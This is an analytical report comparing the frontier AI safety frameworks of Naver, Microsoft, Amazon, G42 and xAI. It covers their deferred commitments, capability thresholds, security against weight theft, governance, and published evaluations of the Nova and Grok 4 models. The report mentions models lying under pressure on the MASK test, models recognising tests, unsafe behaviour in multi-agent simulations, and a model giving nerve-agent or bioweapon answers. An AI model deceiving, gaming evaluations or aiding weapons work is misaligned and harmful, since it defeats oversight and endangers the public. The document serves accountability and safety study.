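In its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), Naver set a goal of assessing frontier AI for the risk of losing control of it every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold before then.

A sixfold rise in performance is an odd measure, since a model that scores 20 per cent on a test can't go on to score 120. Naver therefore uses the computing power that went into training as an estimate. Steady growth would almost never trigger the sixfold rule before the quarterly one, because computing power would have to grow almost 1,300-fold in a year. The sixfold rule is useful mainly when a developer jumps to a much larger model. It could miss improvements from better algorithms. METR's template and the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 include these improvements by using effective compute, with a fourfold rise as the trigger.

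A Naver press release presented the quarterly assessments as settled practice. The framework itself and an August post from Naver (2024) called them "our goal", so missing one would not clearly break a promise.

Naver said the schedule for evaluating "future AI" was "to be determined later", because nobody can evaluate such systems until their capabilities become clearer. The deferral may be less serious than it looks, because Naver defines frontier AI as the most capable systems that exist or will exist within a few years. A future system would presumably be frontier AI by the time it arrived, and the quarterly rule would apply.

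The larger gap is that Naver names no test for loss of control in its quarterly check and no result that would be unacceptable. The datasets it mentions concern Korean culture and society. For misuse, however, the framework clearly states that Naver withholds a general-purpose system that needs more safeguards until it has added them.

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* in July 2026. It omits both the quarterly rule and the sixfold rule, and no longer lists loss of control as a risk. Naver now classifies risks by whom an AI service might harm and whether the harm is to life and safety, economic value or fair treatment. A service that is in a high-risk field and has a high expected impact needs an assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards, but the framework doesn't specify how often.

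According to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026), Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, explained the change by arguing that the challenge had grown from making one model safe to safely running services that combine several models and reach tens of millions of people. This concern is sensible for a search and shopping company, since a model that is safe alone may well cause harm inside a badly designed service. It justifies adding checks on services, but doesn't explain why Naver would drop checks on its most capable models.

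Naver may not have meant to drop them. The new framework doesn't expressly withdraw the old rule, which still appears in a copy of the 2024 document that lists the AI Safety Center as its manager. Naver set up that center in March 2026. If the new framework does replace the old one, Naver has dropped the schedule for future AI without ever writing it. Naver has also made a new promise, again with no trigger or date, to examine "risks that need to be newly defined" as AI agents begin to act for users.

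### The five elements in each clause

The table checks each clause against the definition of a complete deferred commitment. It includes Naver's quarterly rule and METR's template for comparison, although neither is mainly a deferral.

| Clause | Trigger | What the developer will specify or do | Deadline | Person responsible | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: direct screening | Evaluations "mature further" | More direct tests for the five dangers | None | None for this task | The general benchmarks continue |
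| Microsoft: loss of control and manipulation | None | Tests and criteria for acceptable risk | None | None for this task | A pause, but only if Microsoft identifies a risk it can't reduce |
| Magic: dangerous-capability tests | Over 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run | Tests for the listed dangers, and planned safeguards | Before substantial further development or public release | None in the clause | Development halts |
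| Naver: frontier AI (2024) | Three months, or a sixfold rise in performance | An assessment of loss of control, with no named tests | Each quarter, as a goal | None for this task | None |
| Naver: future AI (2024) | Capabilities "become clearer" | How often to test | None | None for this task | None |
| METR: template | Any cheap test at or above its limit, or special training on chemical or biological data | Full evaluations and protections, already written in outline | Security confirmed within four weeks of starting the full evaluations | A named person | Development halts |

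Microsoft and Naver have people who oversee their frameworks as a whole. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates, and under the 2024 framework Naver's board, or its risk management committee, made the final decisions on risk. An outsider can't tell from either arrangement who has to finish a particular test or who should explain why it is late.

Microsoft could fill most of the empty cells in its row on loss of control and manipulation without finishing the research. It could promise that, whenever a model moves to the deeper assessment, the Chief Responsible AI Officer will publish provisional levels for both dangers within 90 days, and that Microsoft won't release the model before then. The levels might be wrong, and a "low" rating from a poor test could give false reassurance. Microsoft could reduce that problem by publishing the doubts about each test that its evaluators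 already have to record for the deeper assessment.

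## Safeguards left for later

A developer may have its tests ready but still lack the safeguards it would need after a bad result. Amazon has promised not to deploy a model that crosses one of its capability thresholds without "appropriate safeguards", but has not specified what they would be. Microsoft and G42 describe safeguards for lower levels of danger but postpone describing some of those for the highest level.

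### What Amazon has promised

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, for the Paris summit. It promised to review the framework at least once a year, so the first review was due by February 2026, though a review need not change the text. The original version was still in use in November 2025, when Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers about its AI safety practices, referred readers to it. Amazon's staff cited it again in a model evaluation in January 2026.

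Amazon tests each frontier model before deployment, and again before any major update that could make it meaningfully more capable. These tests are meant to find the most the model can do. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and tests those too. If they don't reduce the risk enough, Amazon won't deploy the model until it has found better ones, but its framework leaves much else undecided.

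| | Fixed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No public deployment past a threshold without appropriate safeguards | Whether Amazon may go on training the model or using it internally |
| Choice of safeguards | Both safety measures and security measures | Which measures, and how much stronger than today's |
| Timing | Before deployment | When the work starts, and how soon after the threshold security must improve |
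| Standard | Tests must show that the safeguards adequately reduce the risk | What test result counts as adequate |
| Approval | Senior leaders approve the safeguards and decide on release | What evidence would oblige them to refuse |

Amazon's examples of safety measures are removing dangerous material from training data, training models to behave as intended, filtering prompts and answers, making models resistant to malicious fine-tuning by customers, and having procedures for responding to incidents. But Amazon already uses these measures, and it has judged the models it evaluated to be below every threshold, so readers can't tell from the list what it would add for a model that crossed one.

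The closest Amazon's framework comes to a standard is an example in brackets, which suggests that safeguards might work by preventing malicious people from "reliably" drawing out the dangerous ability. Suppose a hundred skilled attackers each spend a week on a model and three of them obtain usable weapon instructions. One reviewer could pass the safeguards because the attacks were unreliable, while another could fail them because three successes are enough for a catastrophe. The framework doesn't specify a number of attempts or an acceptable success rate, so either reviewer could be applying it correctly.

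Amazon also defers some security work, in an appendix on its existing practices. It describes its current controls as a baseline for more advanced ones that it is developing "in the timeframes expected" for the capabilities at its thresholds and beyond. The timing depends on a forecast that Amazon has not published, so outsiders can't tell whether the work is on schedule. If the capabilities arrive earlier than forecast, the new controls could be late. Amazon doesn't promise in the appendix to finish the controls by any particular point, but elsewhere in the framework it promises to implement security measures once it determines that a model has reached a threshold.

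The bar on deployment limits the harm from all these gaps. If a model crosses a threshold before Amazon has chosen its safeguards, Amazon loses sales until it chooses them, which gives it a reason to start early. But the bar offers little protection when staff are already using the model inside the company, and none against theft of its weights. These limits matter most for automated AI research, one of Amazon's three tracked dangers, because a developer would want to use such a model internally first.

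### One threshold for each danger

Amazon sets a single threshold for each danger, with no lower level at which it must begin preparing safeguards. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The instruction must go materially beyond what other public research and tools provide.

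This definition is fairly precise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares it with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the US standards agency NIST, and finds an explicit reliability criterion only in Amazon's. This criterion also makes the threshold harder to reach. A model that enabled one novice in twenty to make a working weapon would be extremely dangerous, but it arguably would not meet the criterion.

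For cyberattacks, the model must help someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the subject discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate the development and use of attacks on them. For AI research, it must be able to replace human researchers and fully automate the development and deployment of models that pose severe risks.

Microsoft places full automation of AI research at its critical level, the highest of four, but requires safeguards from the high level, when a model can do several days' work without help. Amazon has only one threshold for AI research, and it is about as demanding as Microsoft's critical level. A model could therefore do most of a research team's work without Amazon's framework requiring the company to add safeguards.

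Under Amazon's framework, no score or event short of the threshold triggers work on the missing safeguards, though Amazon could set an informal warning level internally. Amazon also tests models during training, so it might discover a dangerous ability before a model is finished, but the safeguards may take longer to complete than the rest of the training run.

### The Nova Premier evaluation

Amazon applied the framework to Nova Premier, then its most capable model, and published the results in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025). The evaluators combined automated tests with human assessments for each of the three dangers. They worked for Amazon, but shared their results on weapons with Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, and their results on AI research with METR.

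The automated tests on weapons covered hazardous knowledge and laboratory procedure. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, Nova Premier scored 84 per cent in biology and 66 per cent in chemistry, only 2 and 3 percentage points above its predecessor, Nova Pro. The gains on procedure were much larger. Scores rose from 34 to 48 per cent on ProtocolQA, where a model must correct an error in a laboratory protocol, and from 10 to 23 per cent on BioLP-Bench, a similar test with open-ended answers. Nova Premier was still well behind human experts, who scored 79 and 38.4 per cent, if Amazon's versions of the tests were comparable to theirs.

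Nemesys then asked the model 120 questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. Three experts scored each response blind.

The model refused 17 per cent of the questions and partly deflected another 18 per cent. It answered the other 78 questions directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for risk (lower is safer).

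Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. It based this on what Krishna and colleagues call a limited exploratory analysis. All 120 questions concerned biology, so the expert scores provide no evidence about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 44 unwanted answers suggest that Amazon's existing safeguards were too weak to rely on if a later model crossed the threshold.

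In cybersecurity, Nova Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on knowledge tests but did no better on forty practical challenges that require breaking into a system or file to recover hidden text. Amazon's security teams also tried to use the model to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown flaws in older versions of open-source software. They judged that it met the safety requirements, but no outside firm reviewed the cybersecurity testing.

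The evaluators tested AI research with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks such as repairing a damaged model. METR examined transcripts from six tasks and found that every solution either did not work or was materially worse than a reference solution. It concluded that Nova Premier had not crossed the threshold and that better prompting or modest fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which copies of the model worked together or competed under pressure to behave unsafely. Automated judges flagged 32.2 per cent of the copies for review, compared with 17.4 per cent for Nova Pro, but Amazon decided that none of the behaviour crossed a threshold.

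Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was safe for public release. This is plausible, particularly for AI research, where the model was plainly far from replacing human researchers. The evidence on biology and cyberattacks is weaker because some of the tests measured the model together with its safeguards. In one cybersecurity challenge, content filters blocked the model before it could write the final attack. METR noticed that filters were also active in the simulations it reviewed and recommended repeating some tests without them. Tests with filters on show roughly what a customer could do, but they can underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do. They also don't meet the framework's requirement to find the most that the model is capable of.

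### The Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation

Amazon evaluated a newer model under the same framework six months later. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nova 2.0 Lite scored almost the same as Nova Premier on the two laboratory tests, with 49 per cent on ProtocolQA and 24 per cent on BioLP-Bench. Amazon also added the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult problems about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists average 22.1 per cent on it even with internet access. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 per cent and Nova Premier 30 per cent.

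The human study was much larger this time. Nemesys recruited nearly 800 participants to measure how much the model helped them plan an attack. It placed the model below the overall threshold for weapons but found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of the plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring on relevant topics.

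Amazon's response is encouraging, since the framework didn't require extra safeguards for a model below the threshold. It also shows why a lower warning level would be useful. Amazon received what amounted to an early warning and decided whether and how to respond without any published rule. Different managers could have read the same study and released the model unchanged because it was below the threshold. Krishna and colleagues don't give the size of the uplift or test results for the new filters, so outsiders can't judge how close the model was to the threshold or whether the response was adequate.

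The cybersecurity testing was more realistic than before. Amazon connected the model to networks built for security training. The model first worked alone, then received more context where it had failed, and finally worked with a person. Amazon found a marginal improvement in cloud security tasks but no material uplift in finding and exploiting new, high-value vulnerabilities.

This result is harder to interpret because Krishna and colleagues at first define the cyber threshold as enabling a "non-expert", whereas the framework refers to a moderately skilled person with undergraduate-level understanding. A non-expert needs more help from a model, so that definition would raise the threshold. They later return to "moderately skilled actors", which suggests a drafting slip, but a developer could weaken a threshold in the same way without announcing the change.

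METR again concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for AI research. It relied mainly on transcripts and benchmark scores from Amazon. Amazon also gave it information to help rule out a severe underestimate of the model's ability and to work out the longest staff could have used the model before its public release. METR said this increased its confidence in the result. Knowing how long staff could have used the model is especially useful because Amazon's bar on deployment doesn't cover internal use.

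### How far the Nova models were from the thresholds

The two evaluations support Amazon's claim that neither model had crossed a threshold, but they don't show how far below the models were. Amazon describes its thresholds in words, and no test score corresponds to one. The results were also mixed, with both models scoring below human experts at correcting laboratory protocols and above them on virology problems. Nemesys judged that Nova Premier already had one necessary ability, but didn't estimate how many others it lacked or how hard they would be to acquire.

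Some of the gap can close quickly. The score on BioLP-Bench more than doubled from Nova Pro to Nova Premier, and Nova 2.0 Lite then roughly matched Premier's score. If one new model can bring an improvement of that size, Amazon could need the safeguards it has not yet written soon after a reassuring evaluation.

Amazon began retiring Nova Premier and most of its other flagship Nova models in 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*, which is based on a Business Insider report. In December 2026 it released Ergo, a model for programming and long tasks that use software tools. Amazon reported that Ergo scored 74.2 per cent on a software engineering benchmark, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026). But MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools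 at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on AI models and chips, said Ergo fell short of the latest closed models in the company's internal tests. On either measure, the Nova results are a poor guide to how close Amazon's best model now is to a threshold.

Ergo also changes which safeguards could work, because Amazon has published its weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model without Amazon's filters or monitoring, and controls against theft are pointless when anyone can download the file. Of the safety measures that Amazon lists, only those built into the model (carefully chosen training data, training in good behaviour and resistance to fine-tuning) remain in downloaded copies. Amazon's framework permits open release of a model below every threshold. But if Amazon later discovered that it had underestimated such a model, it couldn't recall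 the copies or add a filter to them like the one it added after the radiological finding.

### Microsoft's security for the most dangerous models

Microsoft has written more than Amazon about how its safeguards increase with risk. Any model that Microsoft screens for general ability gets baseline security. A high-risk model must be protected against insiders and most cybercrime groups. Microsoft's examples of this protection include encrypted weights, strict limits on which staff can access them, several layers of defence in case one fails, and security testers who imitate thieves.

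For models that pose critical risk, Microsoft promises "the highest level of security safeguards" but concedes that current practice needs further work and investment to protect them effectively. It says the requirements "will likely include" a physical limit on how much data can flow between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world, and a high-trust environment for developers, with features such as tamper-resistant workstations that keep detailed logs.

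The limit on data flow is a clever defence because model weights are very large files, while the answers users receive are small. If the weights fill a terabyte and the connection carries at most one megabyte a second, copying them takes more than eleven days, which gives security staff time to notice. But Microsoft's word "likely" means that neither measure is yet a requirement.

The more serious omission is that Microsoft doesn't say which attackers security should stop at the critical level. At the high level, security should stop most cybercrime groups, and an expert could test whether it does. An obvious candidate for the critical level is a government intelligence agency, which might spend years and large sums on stealing such a model. Microsoft says it uses a framework from RAND, an American research institute, as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights, but it doesn't say which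 of RAND's security levels a critical model must meet.

Microsoft's default is stronger than Amazon's, because Microsoft promises to pause development as well as deployment. The pause seems to also apply to the risk of theft, since Microsoft calls security the framework's first priority. If so, Microsoft should stop work on a critical model with inadequate security. However, it has no written standard of adequate security for critical models, so it would have to set one while the pause was hurting its business. The framework also doesn't name the person who would order the pause.

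A pause works less well for security than for other safeguards. A developer without a good filter can prevent customers from misusing a model by withholding it, but pausing work doesn't make the weights already on its computers harder to steal. Protecting them would take something more drastic, such as deleting them or moving them to machines with no network connection, and Microsoft doesn't promise to do either.

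Microsoft sets security according to the rating a model receives in its deeper assessment, which adds to the problem because a model may have weaker protection for some time before anyone rates it critical. Screening during training reduces this risk by giving staff a chance to pause and review a model that is improving unusually fast. Microsoft also sensibly bases security on the model's rating before safety measures are applied, because a thief could undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. These are good rules for deciding when a model needs the strongest security, but Microsoft hasn't yet developed that security.

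### G42's missing fourth level

G42's framework has four levels of protection for deployed models. The company defines the measures for the first three levels but not for the fourth.

Outsiders can at least see that G42's fourth level is empty and ask about it, whereas readers of Amazon's framework could assume that "appropriate safeguards" refers to a plan kept elsewhere. Because its levels are numbered, G42 could also promise to define the fourth as soon as a model needed the third. It would then have until a model needed the fourth to finish the work.

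G42's conditions for halting deployment and development offer some protection if a model reaches a dangerous capability level before the company has written the safeguards for it. G42 may also be able to adopt safeguards from larger developers that reach the same level earlier, much as it relies on their evaluations to judge its own models. This would save a smaller company a lot of work, but only if the larger developers have written their safeguards and are willing to share the details.

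### Why detailed security can sit beside unwritten safeguards

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI gave Amazon 74 per cent for security and Microsoft 49 per cent, compared with a median of 21 per cent for the broader category of risk treatment. They assess whether commitments are present in a framework rather than how good they are. Amazon could therefore score highly by describing its extensive existing security, even though it hasn't specified the security it will use for dangerous models.

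Almost three of the eight pages in Amazon's framework describe controls that Amazon built for its cloud business. Staff must confirm their identity with a physical security token at least once a day. Two people must approve changes to software, and Amazon keeps records of access to its data centres for at least ten years. It uses mathematical proofs to check critical components such as encryption. Outside reviewers have also examined its claim that no person can gain access to the system that isolates customers' computing. These controls are relevant to protecting a model, and Amazon could describe them in detail because it had already built them for banks, hospitals and governments.

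Securing a model past a threshold is a different task, because the weights could be worth more to an intelligence agency than almost any single customer's data, and researchers need to use and copy them constantly, which creates more chances for theft. Amazon's existing controls might be enough to stop some of these attackers, but the company is developing more advanced controls, so it evidently doesn't expect the existing ones to stop them all.

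Both companies could set a standard for the new controls before inventing them. Microsoft could name the type of attacker that its critical-level security must withstand, as it already does for high-risk models, and Amazon could do the same for its thresholds. This would let outside experts estimate how far current security falls short and which improvements will take longest, without revealing anything useful to a thief. The likely drawback for the companies is that they might not yet be able to meet an honest standard, so a model that reached the threshold early would stay unreleased for longer. But both have already promised to wait in that situation, and without a standard they can end the wait by deciding that the security they have is appropriate.

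## A whole framework left for later at xAI

Microsoft and Amazon left gaps in frameworks that already applied to their models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, at first deferred almost its whole framework. It has since published several fuller versions, but the latest has no numeric limits on risk and doesn't name anyone who can stop a release.

### The draft and its deadline

xAI published its eight-page *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* on 10 February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. It expected the policy to apply to "future models not currently in development" and planned to release an updated version within three months.

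xAI left most of the substance of its draft framework for a later version. It intended to choose its tests and set its limits for malicious use "in a future version", so the draft has placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" where the limits should be. It described its plans for loss of control as "not yet fully developed" and listed its safeguards only as examples that it "may potentially utilize". A few promises were firmer, such as having both its own staff and qualified outsiders attack Grok's safeguards.

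Nine days later, The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' promises, judged that most of the Seoul signatories, including xAI, had failed to keep every part of their promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). On 20 February xAI reissued the draft with a new exception that let Grok answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was already easy to find. This exception is broader than it sounds, because part of the danger is a model gathering scattered public facts into a usable plan.

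When xAI promised an update, it set a deadline and roughly described the work, but it didn't name anyone responsible or say what would happen if it missed the deadline. xAI missed the 10 May deadline, as the Midas Project pointed out and Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The delay had no consequences under the draft, because xAI hadn't promised to hold back any model until the framework was ready.

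The draft was weaker still because it exempted models already in development. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, xAI disclosed that it began training Grok 4 in about September 2024, five months before the draft. Of the models listed, only Grok 4.1 began training after the draft, in about May 2025. The draft therefore probably never governed any model that xAI released while the draft was current.

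### Grok 4 and its late test results

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in its catalogue of AI models. At the launch Musk called it smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines at once, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) recounts. But xAI published no safety report.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no details of the results. xAI didn't answer Nolan's questions.

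The results appeared in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August. The revised framework has the same date, which was 191 days after the draft and 42 days after Grok 4's release. If xAI had promised to finish the framework before releasing another model, customers might have waited six weeks longer for Grok 4.

The card covers biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, persuasion, honesty and willingness to help with crimes. xAI never finalized most of the draft's limits, but the draft's examples allow a rough comparison.

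| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 in August 2025 | Reference score in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 60% | 22.1%, expert virologists |
| BioLP-Bench | 20% | 47% | 38.4%, average expert |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | 87% | 82.2%, GPT-4 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 50% | 79% | 55.3%, GPT-4 |
| Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | 30% | 43% | 35%, leading model of 2024 |
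| MASK, dishonest answers | 50% | 43% | None |

Grok 4 exceeded all five example limits on dangerous abilities. It also scored well above human experts on the virology and laboratory tests, although xAI used only the virology questions without images.

This doesn't prove that Grok 4 would have failed to meet the draft's limits. xAI removed the model's safeguards for the ability tests, but in the draft it planned to use the limits to judge whether safeguards were adequate. It may have meant the limits for a model with its safeguards on, which would explain why GPT-4, from 2023, had already exceeded two of them. But xAI published no scores for Grok 4 on these tests with safeguards on, so outsiders couldn't check that reading.

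xAI's case for releasing the model rested on its safeguards. It added filters for biological and chemical weapons and put safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It reported that Grok 4 then answered at most 1 per cent of a set of harmful queries, even when testers used common tricks to get round its training. The figure was 14 per cent in a test where the model could take actions with software tools. With the safeguards in place, xAI judged the overall risk to be low.

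These results describe the model in August, so they don't show how safe it was for its first six weeks. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at launch. It also reported that the model still complied with a direct request for instructions to make a nerve agent after xAI published the card, but that the model had stopped complying about a week later. This check was informal, but its result is hard to reconcile with xAI's figures unless the company's test queries made their harmful intent unusually obvious.

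Microsoft found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and offered through the same service, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. xAI cited third-party tests showing that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional, and the card at first named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester. The blog AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI removed the institute's name a day or two later but kept the claim, without announcing the change or updating the card's date. The blog didn't know why xAI had made the change.

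xAI's reporting has since improved. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, the company tested that model before release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, includes assessments of weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under the framework then in force.

### Four versions compared

xAI's main versions after the draft are the *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August; the December framework; and the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June.

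| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Future models not yet in development; malicious use and loss of control | xAI's models; the same two risks | xAI's models; the same two risks, including catastrophic risk as California defines it | Frontier models; weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Numeric limits | Placeholders with examples | Two | The same two | None |
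| Safeguards | Examples xAI might use | Refusal training, system prompts and filters | The same | The same types, "as appropriate", with more for cyberattacks |
| External testing | Outsiders to attack the safeguards | No firm promise; xAI cites outside hacking tests | The same | No promise that outsiders will test models |
| Governance | A risk owner planned for each of three areas | Risk owners, with no areas given | Risk owners, who also audit | Risk owners, plus legal and compliance reviews |
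| Condition for release | Scores within the limits, unless benefits outweigh risks | A balance of factors, including the limits | The same, with a review before release | xAI must judge the risks acceptable |
| Revision | Within three months | Continuous, with no date | Continuous, and before major new capabilities | Periodic, with "significant changes" expected |

xAI has not explained these changes publicly. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that could be retrieved, and looked for each company's own account of what it had changed. xAI had revised its framework four times without publishing an account of any kind, and it was the only developer for which Zhu found none. Anthropic, by contrast, has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Readers of xAI's framework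 have to compare the versions themselves, and even then they can't learn the reasons for a change.

### The numeric limits

In August 2025 xAI replaced the draft's placeholders with two limits on deployment. For biology and chemistry, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries from an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI didn't specify whether the queries would include attempts to get round the safeguards. The Grok 4 model card gives results for a broader set of harmful queries but no separate result for this test.

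For loss of control, the requirement was that the model answer fewer than half the questions dishonestly on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The evaluators ask about the mammoths again without the pressure, and count the first answer as a lie if it contradicts the second.

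AI Lab Watch argued that this has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. A model with harmful goals of its own could still answer the test questions honestly, or behave well because it recognised a test. In the same framework, xAI acknowledged the problem of models recognising tests. The limit is also looser than it looks, because evasive answers don't count as dishonest. Grok 2, for example, lied on 63 per cent of the questions and answered only 14 per cent honestly.

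Although the limit was poor, it soon proved useful to outsiders. A week after publishing it, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. AI Lab Watch objected that the limit made no exception for either reason.

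xAI does have a possible defence in the framework's section on deployment, where it calls it "conceivable" that a release's benefits could outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. But if that clause covers Grok Code Fast 1, the limit was closer to guidance than to a rule.

For both kinds of risk, xAI also planned to "add additional thresholds tied to other benchmarks". It repeated this promise in December without having added any. In June 2026 it removed the promise and both existing limits.

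xAI now refers to acceptance criteria, "risk tiers" and safety margins for each danger, but it doesn't publish any of them. It may have written them and kept them private. Either way, if another model scored 71.9 per cent on MASK, outsiders would have no published limit to compare it with.

### From "would" to "may"

Stelling and colleagues found that xAI weakened its framework between the first two versions. The steps for an emergency, such as an imminent loss of control, are a clear example. In the draft, xAI said it "would immediately notify" law enforcement, but in the August version it said it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. It made the same change from "would" to "may" for suspending users' accounts, shutting down a dangerous system and reviewing the incident afterwards.

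The draft used "would" partly because it described a policy that was not yet in force. But the natural replacement was "will". Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50 per cent for its escalation procedures, which they found more detailed than most but weakened by the discretion at each step.

Another change affected ordinary releases. In the draft, xAI considered safeguards adequate "only if" a model's scores were within the limits. In August, it wrote instead that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on the scores.

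The June 2026 version reverses some of this. Under it, xAI "will investigate" serious incidents, contain them if necessary, and send incident reports to the authorities when the law requires it. The specific steps are still optional, including shutting down a system that xAI has decided would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk.

### What the June 2026 framework leaves open

xAI expects "significant changes" to the framework as its models become more capable. This is a reasonable prediction but not a deferred commitment, because xAI doesn't identify any gap that it will fill.

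xAI is still "developing training methods" to make its models resist requests for help with highly damaging attacks. It also continues "to work towards" tests of loss of control in realistic settings. Both passages are the same as in August 2025, so after ten months outsiders can't tell whether the research has progressed. They are research aims with no date, and no release depends on their success.

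The testing schedule is only partly fixed. xAI will carry out a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Between these assessments, it "may" run smaller evaluations after events such as a model update or a serious incident.

xAI's main justification is that nobody can anticipate every use of a general-purpose model, and that exact scenarios for loss of control are "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". This is a fair reason for caution about numbers in that area. It doesn't explain the removal of detail on biology and chemistry, where xAI had already set a limit. Until June it had also published a list of the steps towards a weapon that its filters should block, such as acquiring restricted pathogens or getting round export controls. The new version refers to "critical steps" without listing them.

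In other respects the June framework is stronger. xAI now promises to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and to release a model publicly only after evaluating it. The earlier versions had no comparable restriction on development. xAI also dropped the exception for easily found information and the clause that allowed benefits to outweigh a bad benchmark result.

xAI's treatment of cyberattacks has changed most. In 2025 it relied on training and instructing its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, arguing that the models were weaker than professional hackers. It now accepts that frontier models can give attackers meaningful help, and adds filters and monitoring.

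xAI has also responded, at least on paper, to one of AI Lab Watch's main criticisms. In August 2025 it claimed that its security could stop a motivated thief who wasn't working for a government, but gave almost no supporting detail. AI Lab Watch considered the claim implausible and suggested that an auditor could check it. In December xAI mentioned encrypted weights and limits on staff access. By June it had named the security standards it uses and promised to maintain a written security goal that covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers. It hasn't promised to publish that goal.

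### Who can stop a release

The draft was the most specific version about who would be responsible for risks. xAI intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI kept this deferred commitment, because the later versions mention risk owners without giving their areas or job titles.

In December xAI also made the risk owners responsible for periodic audits. This provided little independent check, since they would be auditing their own work, but in June xAI replaced even these audits with "ongoing legal and compliance reviews". The governance section is now two sentences long.

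xAI's framework doesn't identify the person or committee that decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. It also doesn't explain who reviews that decision, whether the reviewers are independent of the team that built the model, or what happens if they disagree. It's unclear whether a risk owner can block a release or only advise against it. xAI says it "maintains internal governance structures", so it may have settled these questions privately, but it doesn't promise to publish the answers.

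Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) makes a similar criticism of five developers, including xAI. It describes their updated frameworks as fuller but says they sometimes lack numeric thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. The only outside evaluations that xAI's June version clearly provides for are of information security.

Cohere has a thinner framework than xAI but is clearer about who is responsible. Its chief executive delegates authority over risk to the Chief Scientist, whereas xAI doesn't identify who applies its new halting rule. But Cohere has no halting conditions, so no rule requires the Chief Scientist to use that authority. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere only 7 per cent for governance, compared with 16 per cent for an earlier version of xAI's framework. Both companies scored 10 per cent for their rules on whether to release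 a model and zero for structured risk reports to senior management and the board.

G42 has named the members of its governance board by job title: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. The board and senior executives receive detailed results from G42's capability evaluations at least every six months. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90 per cent for its risk committee and gave xAI and Cohere zero on the same criterion.

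## Whether capability can arrive before the procedures do

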